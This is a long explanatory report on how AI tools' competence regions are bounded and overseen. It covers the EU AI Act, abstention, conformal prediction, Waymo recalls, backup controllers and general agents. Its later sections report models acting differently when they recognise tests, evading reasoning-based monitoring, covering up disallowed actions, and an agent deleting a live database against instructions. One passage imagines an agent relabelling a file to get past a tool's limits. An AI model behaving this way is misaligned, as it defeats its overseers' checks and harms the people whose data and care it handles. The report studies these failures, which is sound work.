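Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*). The overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and remain aware of automation bias.

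A provider can't explain limitations it hasn't discovered, so a hospital's reviewers could meet every condition in the article and still not know about a region where the tool fails.

The trial of AI-trained doctors suggests that awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the law makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness, although some causes of the bias lie in the organisation that uses the system. A separate article requires that organisation to assign competent overseers. Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the provider's duty to be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

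The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. If two reviewers each caught 40 percent of errors independently, they would catch 64 percent between them. They would catch fewer if the same convincing outputs misled both.

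None of these requirements applies yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the AI Act to postpone them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. They were postponed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first standard, on quality management, came out that month, and the rest are still in development. Laux and Ruschemeier want such standards to refer to the latest research on automation bias.

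## Can cautious use keep a tool within its competence?

Users can also try to keep a tool away from the cases it gets wrong. They can let it decline doubtful cases, use it only where someone has tested it, keep a simpler system ready to take over, or check each answer before acting on it. Most of these precautions need some sign that distinguishes the cases the tool handles well from the rest, and there may be no such sign if the failure region is hidden.

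### Declining doubtful cases

Abstention is a tool's refusal to answer, with the case passed to a person or a simpler system. Usually the tool answers only when its confidence *c(x)* reaches a threshold *τ*. The share of cases it answers and its error rate on them are then

$$A(\tau) = P(c(x) \ge \tau), \qquad E(\tau) = P(\text{wrong} \mid c(x) \ge \tau).$$

Raising the confidence threshold reduces the share of cases the tool answers. It reduces the error rate among those answers only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence scores than correct ones.

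The hypothetical scan reader was wrong on 3.5 percent of scans at the hospital where 5 percent of scans fell in its failure region. Suppose it gives no reading for the 20 percent of scans where its confidence is lowest, and that its confidence is unrelated to its errors within each kind of scan.

| Share of the failure region that it declines | Error rate on the scans it answers |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9% |
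| 20% (equally confident on both kinds of scan) | 3.5% |
| 0% (more confident in the failure region) | 4.2% |

In the last row, the tool declines only scans it usually gets right, so its error rate rises. KataGo's ring failures and AlphaFold 3's predictions for heavily mutated proteins are real examples of such misplaced confidence.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best threshold in 1970. If an error costs *L*, a referral costs *r* and the tool's probability of error on a case is *p(x)*, the tool should decline whenever

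$$p(x)\,L > r.$$

If a wrong answer costs 50 times as much as a radiologist's reading, the scan reader should decline any scan on which it has more than a 2 percent chance of being wrong. It would then decline every scan in the failure region and answer the rest. But a hospital that knew that chance for every scan would already know the competence region.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

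Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, uses a tool's confidence scores, even if they are unreliable, to produce a set of possible answers. The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer with a probability that the user chooses. The scan reader's set could contain "flag", "don't flag" or both, and the hospital could treat "both" as a refusal.

To set this up, the hospital collects *n* scans with known answers that the tool did not train on. It gives each scan a score for how badly the right answer fits the tool's output, such as one minus the probability the tool assigned to that answer. It then sorts the scores and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as a cut-off. With 999 scans and *α* set to 1 percent, that is the 990th smallest. For each new scan *X*, the set *C(X)* includes every answer that scores no higher than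 the cut-off, and the right answer *Y* satisfies

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any position among the 1,000, so it has at least a 99 percent chance of being among the lowest 990. This is true even if the tool is bad, though a bad tool will answer "both" more often.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old and new cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A hospital with different machines breaks this assumption. Suppose the scan reader's maker sets *α* to 0.2 percent, using scans of which only 0.1 percent fall in the failure region. If the tool is never unsure in that region, its sets there will contain the right answer only 40 percent of the time. If the region makes up 5 percent of the hospital's scans, about 3.1 percent of all sets at the hospital will omit the right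 answer, which is 15 times the promised rate.

The hospital could restore the guarantee by repeating the procedure with its own scans, but the guarantee would still hold only on average across all scans. For a group that makes up a share *p* of the scans, it limits the rate of wrong sets only to *α*/*p*. If *α* is 5 percent and the failure region contains 5 percent of the scans, every set in that region could be wrong without breaking the guarantee.

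Lowering *α* to 1 percent would limit wrong sets in the region to 20 percent. But if the tool's confidence is unrelated to its errors, the tool could achieve this only by answering "both" on about 71 percent of all the hospital's scans. The hospital would lose most of the tool's benefit, though it would at least notice that something was wrong.

Developers can give each group of inputs its own guarantee by calibrating on it separately, if they know which groups to separate. Barber, Candès and colleagues proved in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2021) that no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input without further assumptions about the data. Conformal prediction therefore works well for controlling errors on kinds of input that people can name and sample, but it can't find regions where they don't suspect the tool is unreliable.

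### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Some AI tools already use a one-sided form of abstention. They report a chest X-ray on their own only if they classify it as normal, and pass every other image to a radiologist. The UK review *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, published in April 2026, considers whether hospitals should allow this. The UK has 30 percent fewer radiologists than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report.

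Studies cited in the review found that, with a cautious threshold, such tools could detect over 99 percent of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28 to 67 percent of normal ones. Out of 1,000 X-rays, half of them normal, a tool with exactly 99 percent sensitivity would report 145 to 340 as normal without a radiologist. Five of those (1.5 to 3.4 percent) would be abnormal. Radiologists would still have to read the other 660 to 855.

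The threshold also depends on what "normal" means. According to the review, researchers define it differently, and an X-ray that is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease might not be normal for a healthy young one. A correct report can also be insufficient. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal, and the tool may not consider the patient's history.

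UK rules on medical radiation require a person to sign off each report, so hospitals can't yet use these tools without a radiologist. A tool made by Oxipit has European approval for autonomous use. The review supports changing the UK rules once regulators have agreed on safety standards and a definition of "normal". It also warns that radiologists who see mostly abnormal images may become more tired and less sure what a normal image looks like. Mixing some normal X-rays into their work would help, but would save less time.

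The Swedish MASAI trial tested a more cautious arrangement for breast screening. A radiologist still read every mammogram, but the AI's risk score determined whether a second radiologist read it too. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readings. With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers.

*The Lancet* published the latest results in January 2026. They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for showing that AI was not meaningfully worse, but did not show that it reduced interval cancers.

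MASAI is unusually strong evidence because it measured outcomes for the AI and radiologists working together, including cancers that both missed. Nobody had to map the AI's competence region first. But the trial used one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country, so a hospital with other machines can't assume it would get the same results.

### Driverless taxis on familiar streets

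Driverless taxis are the largest test of restricting a tool to places where it has a track record. Waymo, the biggest US operator, runs them in 15 metropolitan areas. Before opening in a new city, it tests its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports on its safety website that, compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95 percent fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 95 percent figure implies about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

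*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study of crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Companies had to report even trivial bumps, which most human drivers never report, so the researchers read descriptions of 736 incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, they also found a large difference, with Waymo's driverless cars having 68 percent fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

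According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, but the sample there was small. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

Nobody has a complete list of the street scenes that confuse Waymo's software. But Waymo's record is good evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers on the streets where they operate, because they have met the usual mix of scenes there over many millions of miles. Both comparisons exclude freeways, where human drivers have 22 percent of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Waymo's data also include little or no snow and too few miles to compare deaths. Teoh and colleagues warn that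 their results may not apply to places where Waymo expands later.

### What the recalls reveal

Waymo's recalls show what happened when its cars met conditions that this record did not cover well.

| Date of recall | Vehicles | Problem | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars that had stopped for school buses moved off too soon | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for floodwater but did not stop | No driving where floods on faster roads were likely |
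| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway work zones | Pause in freeway driving, then new software |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |

The school-bus failure happened on streets where the cars already drove. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a notice that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, attributes the failure to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The cars already had a long-standing feature that stopped them from blocking buses. The new release changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour, and the software in some cars then wrongly classified them as being in a school bus's way. Those cars drove on while the bus's lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo knows of 12 resulting citations and no collisions.

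Waymo's competence region had therefore shrunk, although its stated operating conditions had not changed. The company's safety figures combine miles from many software versions, so even a long record can include relatively few miles driven by the current version.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the empty car in the flooding case recognised that the water ahead might be too deep, but it continued at reduced speed instead of responding safely. That same day, Waymo changed its maps and used weather controls to keep its whole fleet away from similar roads when flooding was likely. Waymo could restrict every car so quickly because it owns them all and can control where they go, but few makers of medical tools could do the same.

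Waymo's restrictions did not prevent repeated failures on freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cars that drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It began installing new software on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

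*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes another 11 times between October 1 and early November. Waymo says that none of these incidents caused a collision or an injury. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo then stopped freeway trips in every market. Waymo filed a recall on the same day for another fault, in which cars failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, but it had already fixed that fault with new software.

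The freeway failures came in clusters. Five of the six Phoenix cars made their mistake on one day, and all seven Bay Area cars made theirs on another. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, all the others that reach it may too. A thousand cars passing through the same road layout are therefore not a thousand independent tests.

The restrictions probably prevented some further entries while they lasted. But each followed a failure, and freeway driving resumed in June based on a fix that proved inadequate. As with KataGo's retraining, fixing the known cases did not show how the software would handle similar new ones.

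### Local tests for the scan reader

Hospitals can apply the same kind of restriction to medical tools. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue that a tool's accuracy depends partly on the hospital using it. They compare this with antibiotic resistance, which varies from place to place, so hospitals keep local records of which drugs work against which bacteria. Awais and Rehman want a similar profile for each AI tool, with separate results for different scanners, scanning protocols and patient groups. If a tool did badly on one scanner, the hospital could adjust the tool's threshold for that scanner or stop using the tool with it.

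Testing the scan reader separately on each combination of scanner and protocol would probably expose its failure region if an unusual machine caused the failures, but it would take a lot of checking. Suppose a hospital has six models of scanner, uses four protocols on each, and approves a combination only after evidence that the error rate is below 1 percent. By the rule of three, that takes 300 scans without an error for each combination, or 7,200 in all. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would pass this test only 22 percent of the time, so the hospital would need even larger samples to avoid rejecting good combinations by chance.

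Awais and Rehman accept a smaller minimum for hospitals with few resources, such as one representative set of local scans with results compared across the main scanners. This could reveal a large problem on a common scanner, but it would provide little evidence about rare ones. It would also miss a failure region that depended on something other than the scanner, protocol or patient group.

### A simpler controller in reserve

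Some systems can tolerate an unreliable tool because a simpler controller is ready to take over. The computer scientist Lui Sha described this design in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Let *R* be the set of states from which engineers have proved that the simple controller can keep the system safe. The complex tool may take action *a* in state *x* only if

$$x' \in R \quad \text{for every state } x' \text{ that could follow.}$$

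If a proposed action fails this test, the simple controller takes over. A system that starts in *R* then never leaves it, however bad the tool's proposals are. Engineers don't need to know the tool's competence region, because the tool's errors only make the simple controller take over more often.

They do need an accurate account of the system's state and of what could happen next. Consider a car whose simple controller can only brake. At speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and braking deceleration *b*, it needs a clear distance of

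$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With a delay of half a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 39 metres to stop at 45 mph and about 15 metres at 25 mph. A rule that kept this much road clear would prevent collisions with stationary objects, however the car's software classified them. But a pedestrian can step into the road, so the controller also has to predict movement, which the Tempe system failed to do correctly. If the controller assumed that everyone on the pavement might step out at any moment, the car would hardly move in a city, and on a freeway, stopping can itself be dangerous.

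This design therefore suits systems with reliable sensors and well-understood physics, such as parts of an aircraft's flight controls. The invented aircraft controller could be acceptable if a proven controller could recover from anything it was allowed to do, though there may be no time to recover near the ground. The scan reader has no such backup, because no simple program can read scans reliably.

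Engineers can also switch between several components designed for different conditions. In *Context-Aware Input Selection Using Operational Design Domain*, Torens, Schirmer and Durak describe a method for an aircraft with a laser altimeter for heights up to 30 metres and a satellite-based one for 15 to 1,000 metres. Before each step, the method works out which states could come next and switches on enough components to cover them all, where possible. Their proposal also covers neural networks trained to detect people from different heights.

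The method guarantees that the aircraft will use a component within its stated envelope whenever one is available. This is a strong guarantee for an altimeter with a known range. But a neural network could miss a person at a height within its stated envelope, and the method would still select the network.

### Testing an answer before using it

A drug company can use a co-folding model to predict which molecules will bind to a protein, then make the most promising ones and measure whether they bind. A wrong prediction wastes a test but doesn't reach a patient. The company can therefore use the model safely without knowing where it is competent or trusting its confidence scores.

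The company still has to run more tests when the model is less competent. If a share *h* of the model's suggestions work, the company needs about 3/*h* tests for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. On familiar proteins, where perhaps 20 percent of suggestions work, 14 tests would be enough. If only 2 percent work on an unfamiliar protein, it would need 149. The company will soon notice the difference, and it can stop using the model for that project.

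Laboratory tests catch only errors in the properties they measure. A molecule can bind to its target as predicted and still be toxic, so companies also test drugs in animals and people. They also won't discover good molecules that the model rejected, because they never make them. Some tools' outputs can't be tested before they are acted on. For example, the only way to find out whether a self-driving car chose a safe path through traffic may be to let it drive that path.

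### Lost benefits and pressure to widen use

Every precaution leaves some useful work undone. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles on city streets than human drivers do. Keeping the cars off those streets until someone had mapped all their failures would therefore probably lead to more injuries than it prevented. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that releasing driverless cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones.

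That argument depends on evidence that the tool is already better than the alternative where people would use it. Waymo has such evidence for streets in several cities but has not published a comparison for freeways. The drawbacks of staying off freeways are easier to see. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* notes that avoiding freeways can lengthen rides, and that customers in San Francisco and Los Angeles had complained about slow trips before Waymo began using freeways.

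Complaints like these give a company a reason to widen a tool's use before it has much evidence about the new conditions. Public bodies face similar pressure, as British police chiefs did when they dropped the stricter face-matching threshold. The benefits of a restriction are harder to notice because nobody can point to the crash or wrongful arrest it prevented.

A good safety record can add to the pressure to expand a tool's use, because it makes expansion look safe. Waymo is preparing to operate in more than 20 additional cities, including London and Tokyo, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. People drive on the left in both cities, so even 271 million miles on American roads are limited evidence of how well the cars will drive there.

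## Is general AI's competence region any better known?

Waymo's record looks good partly because human drivers, the alternative, crash more often. For many office and hospital jobs, the alternative to a narrow tool is increasingly a general model. A narrow tool's hidden failure region is therefore a reason to avoid it only if general AI would do better.

### A stated envelope with almost no limits

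A general model barely has a stated envelope. Developers publish lists of forbidden uses, but these mostly cover harm rather than competence, and the model will attempt nearly anything else. By the definition used for narrow tools, almost any kind of request it handles badly is therefore a failure region.

The hypothetical X-ray tool's overall error rate was an average over two kinds of image, weighted by how common each was. Calculating the same figure for a general model would require a list of the tasks people will give it and a definition of error for each one, and open-ended writing often has no such definition. Relins and Birks add that evidence about general AI transfers poorly between uses. A study of one face-matching program helps predict how the same program will perform elsewhere, because the task stays the same. A study of how well a model summarises burglary reports might be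 little help to someone who wants it to summarise concerns about a child's safety.

This objection is much weaker when a general model does a single job with clear answers, like the appointment scheduler described earlier.

### Consistency over repeated runs

Even when answers are easy to check, an average score can make a general agent look more dependable than it is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, agents issue refunds and change bookings in simulated airline customer service. The researchers kept only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

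Each agent attempted every task five times. If it succeeds in a share *s* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

$$1 - 4s(1-s).$$

This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The agent's overall consistency is the average over all tasks.

Suppose two agents both succeed on 80 percent of attempts. One always completes the same four fifths of the tasks and always fails the rest, so its consistency is 1. The other has an 80 percent chance on every task, which gives a consistency of 0.36 over many attempts. If a company requires 90 percent success, the first agent's competence region covers four fifths of the tasks, and the company can find it by trying each task a few times. The second agent has no competence region by that standard. It would still look capable in a demonstration, because it would almost certainly complete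 any task at least once in five attempts, although it would succeed all five times only about a third of the time.

Rabanser and colleagues found only modest consistency in every model, including the latest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. A typical scan-reading tool, by contrast, gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so engineers can reproduce and study its mistakes.

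The researchers combined consistency with other measures into a reliability score, which rose much more slowly than accuracy over the 24 months. It improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest customer service may be easier to do consistently because it is more structured. If so, people can gain some of the reliability of a narrow tool by giving a general model a narrow job. But the study covered only two sets of tasks, with one agent design for each, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

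### Do general models know when they are wrong?

An inconsistent agent would be less of a problem if its confidence told users which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after finishing a task, then measured calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80 percent of the tasks where it reports 80 percent confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure:

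$$D = P(c_{\text{success}} > c_{\text{failure}}).$$

Ratings that have nothing to do with success would score about 0.5.

An agent can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. If it succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and reports 80 percent confidence in every one, its users know how many mistakes to expect but not which answers are more likely to be wrong. Using its confidence to choose which answers a person checks would be no better than choosing at random.

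Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Users can also correct calibration more easily than discrimination. If an agent succeeds only 80 percent of the time when it reports 95 percent confidence, they can treat 95 as 80. That adjustment doesn't help them tell a correct answer from a wrong one with the same rating.

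General models therefore have much the same weakness as the protein programs, which gave useful confidence scores but still made many errors with high confidence. General models seem most likely to detect their own mistakes on structured tasks, where a narrow tool is also most likely to be available.

### Good behaviour in tests and in use

A general agent can complete its task and still do something its operators would have forbidden, so they need to know where it behaves well as well as where it is skilful. Tests are a less reliable guide to behaviour than to skill, because some models can recognise when they are being tested. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on how models work internally, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's evaluations only because it recognised that they were tests. Developers of a narrow tool that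 reads scans don't have this reason to doubt a test score, though they have many others.

Developers use alignment training to make models act as intended. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic warns that this training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. In earlier experiments, Anthropic trained a model on ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests. The model then misbehaved less on that test but not in separate audits, so the training made the test less informative without making the model much safer. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, had effects that carried over to very different situations.

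*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives more reason for optimism. In the study, AI agents devised training methods for ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a separate benchmark, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These fixes carried over better than KataGo's retraining did, but researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems.

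Monitoring may become harder as models improve. Developers often check for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

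These problems also occur outside laboratory tests. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June, and had often taken months to discover or disclose them.

### Broad training and unfamiliar inputs

Broad training can also prevent errors, because an input that is strange to a narrow tool may be familiar to a general model. Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI found a large effect of this kind in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained CLIP, an image model that can sort pictures into any categories a user describes in words, on 400 million captioned images from the internet. They compared it with a network trained only on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

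| Test images | Network trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Household objects in unusual positions | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The two models were equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but CLIP was far more accurate on the unfamiliar collections. Adapting CLIP to ImageNet's labelled photographs raised its accuracy on the standard test by 9.2 percentage points but slightly lowered its average accuracy on those collections. Specialising a broad model can therefore improve its test score without making it more dependable on unusual inputs.

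CLIP also had surprising failure regions. It correctly read only 88 percent of the handwritten digits in a classic test, fewer than a simple program that learned from the raw pixels. CLIP's training data contained almost nothing that looked like those digits. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) later attributed CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar images mainly to the diversity of its training data. This diversity made CLIP's competence region larger but did not show where it ended.

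CLIP only matches images with text, so it is not general AI, and its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But the same mechanism probably benefits general models, which learn from much more varied data than any scan reader.

General agents can also adapt when the systems around them change. Rabanser and colleagues gave tools a 20 percent chance of timing out or returning malformed data, and in separate tests changed the names and data formats that the tools used. Most models did nearly as well under both kinds of disruption as they did without them. At Mayo Clinic, a much smaller change, to the text description attached to some scans, had stopped those scans from reaching a narrow algorithm. Many of the agents in Rabanser's tests had more trouble with reworded user requests than with broken tools.

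### Microsoft's diagnostic system

A general system can also ask for information it lacks. If it asked the smoker with a normal X-ray about symptoms, it might order the CT scan the patient needs.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO works in this way, using general models as a panel of agents that question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a study, published in *Science* in October, that compared it with generalist doctors on simulated patients. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time and doctors with reference materials 36 percent. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent. A Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), adds that there were 304 very hard cases and that doctors without reference materials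 got 22 percent of them right.

Much of the system's performance comes from the underlying models. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian news article, that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that the panel arrangement improved results further. Neither model is a specialist medical one, so the study is good evidence that broad training can produce skill across many diseases, including rare ones.

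The comparison may overstate the system's advantage, because the doctors worked alone, and hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients. Real patients forget symptoms, and their condition can change while a doctor waits for a test. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study of real patients.

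Even in simulation, the score implies that the system got about 52 of the 304 hard cases wrong, and a doctor can't tell from an average which kinds of patient those were. The study also compared MAI-DxO with doctors rather than with narrow tools, so a hospital can't conclude from it that a general model would read scans better than its scan reader does.

### A missed tumour and a deleted database

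The two kinds of system also tend to fail differently. A scan reader typically fails by missing a tumour, but a general agent with access to a company's computers can delete the company's data. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions not to. A similar agent with access to a hospital's patient records could delete those too.

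| | Scan reader misses a tumour | Agent deletes patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Known if the hospital checks enough scans | Probably low, but hard to estimate |
| Size | One patient each time, but the error can recur | Possibly thousands of patients at once |
| Detection | Slow, because the scan looks like a healthy one to the tool's users | Fast, because staff need the records |
| Reversibility | Poor if treatment comes too late | Good with a recent backup |

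The deletion is worse only in some of these respects. If the agent had secretly copied the records to an outside server instead, staff might not notice for months, and nobody could undo the leak. Agents can also hide what they did. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other AI systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions, which a scan reader cannot do. Dobbe argues that it is often unrealistic to expect ordinary users to spot a general model's malfunctions, and that developers should take responsibility for those they can foresee.

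A general agent's failures can be larger than a narrow tool's but also rarer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hospital's agent does 1,000 tasks a day and destroys or leaks records once in a million tasks. That would happen on average once every 1,000 days, or just under three years. In that time, a scan reader that reads 100 scans a day and is wrong on 3.5 percent of them would make about 3,500 errors. Many of these would be false alarms or would do no lasting harm, but the scan reader could still easily do more damage in total.

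However, the hospital could predict the scan reader's damage much more easily. It could estimate the tool's error rate by checking a few hundred scans. By the rule of three, it would need to see the agent complete 3 million tasks without a serious failure to be 95 percent confident that the agent's rate of serious failure was below one in a million. That would take more than eight years, and the evidence would lose much of its value if staff began giving the agent different work or its developer updated the model.

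The agent has an advantage because the hospital can limit the worst case without knowing this rate. Read-only access would prevent the agent from deleting anything, though it could still leak what it read. The hospital can't restrict the scan reader in the same way.

### General agents that call narrow tools

People can also combine the two by having a general agent call narrow tools. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (M. Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes an early example, ChemCrow, which gave the language model GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools for tasks such as planning how to make a molecule. Expert chemists judged ChemCrow's answers more accurate than those of GPT-4 alone. But when GPT-4 judged the answers, it tended to prefer those written without the tools, which were often wrong but sounded fluent and complete. Current models are far more capable, so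 they may make this mistake less often, but they still have to decide when a tool is more trustworthy than their own answer.

The opposite mistake is to trust a tool that is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues' tests with broken tools are weak evidence of how often agents do this, because a timeout or a malformed reply is obvious, while a wrong answer in the correct format looks like any other answer. Mayo Clinic's monitoring software had the same gap.

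Undetected errors also accumulate when an agent makes many calls. If a tool has error rate *e*, the agent catches a share *c* of its errors, and errors are independent, the probability that at least one uncaught error affects a task with *n* calls is

$$P = 1 - \bigl(1 - e(1-c)\bigr)^n.$$

Suppose an agent writes a report on ten patients from the hospital with the unusual machine, using the invented scan reader once for each patient. The tool is wrong on 3.5 percent of scans there. If the agent accepts every answer, the report will contain at least one error 30 percent of the time. If the agent catches 80 percent of the tool's errors, this falls to 7 percent. But if all ten scans came from the failure region, where the tool is wrong on 60 percent, an agent that catches 80 percent of errors would still produce a report with at least one error 72 percent of the time.

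An agent can catch a tool's errors only if it has evidence the tool lacks. It might read in the scan's file that the image came from an unusual machine, compare the result with the patient's history, or run a second tool that works differently. A drug-discovery agent could check a co-folding model's answer with physics-based software. Without such evidence, the agent is in the same position as the doctor who didn't know about the failure region, and will usually do best to accept the tool's answer.

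Breadth may help the agent find this evidence, but it can also lead it to use a tool on cases the tool wasn't designed for. If the scan reader accepts only frontal X-rays of adults and the only image available is a child's, a person might stop, but an agent trying to finish its task could relabel the file and submit it. Developers can prevent some of this by putting ordinary code between the agent and the tool, like the monitor that checked the drone's height and camera angle. The code could read the patient's age from hospital records that the agent isn't permitted to change, and reject the image. It would still accept an adult's scan from the unusual machine, because nobody had written a rule about that machine into the envelope.
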